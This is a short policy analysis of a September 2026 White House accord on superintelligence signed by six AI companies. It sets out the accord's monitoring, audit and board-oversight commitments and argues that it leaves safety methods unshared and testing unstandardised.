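President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the whole system.

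None of these commitments requires a company to share a safety method. The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The companies did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they could come to use those meetings to share methods. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal rules, so it doesn't protect the meetings from antitrust law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also sets no common testing method. That will make it harder for one company's auditor to show that a rival's method works better.
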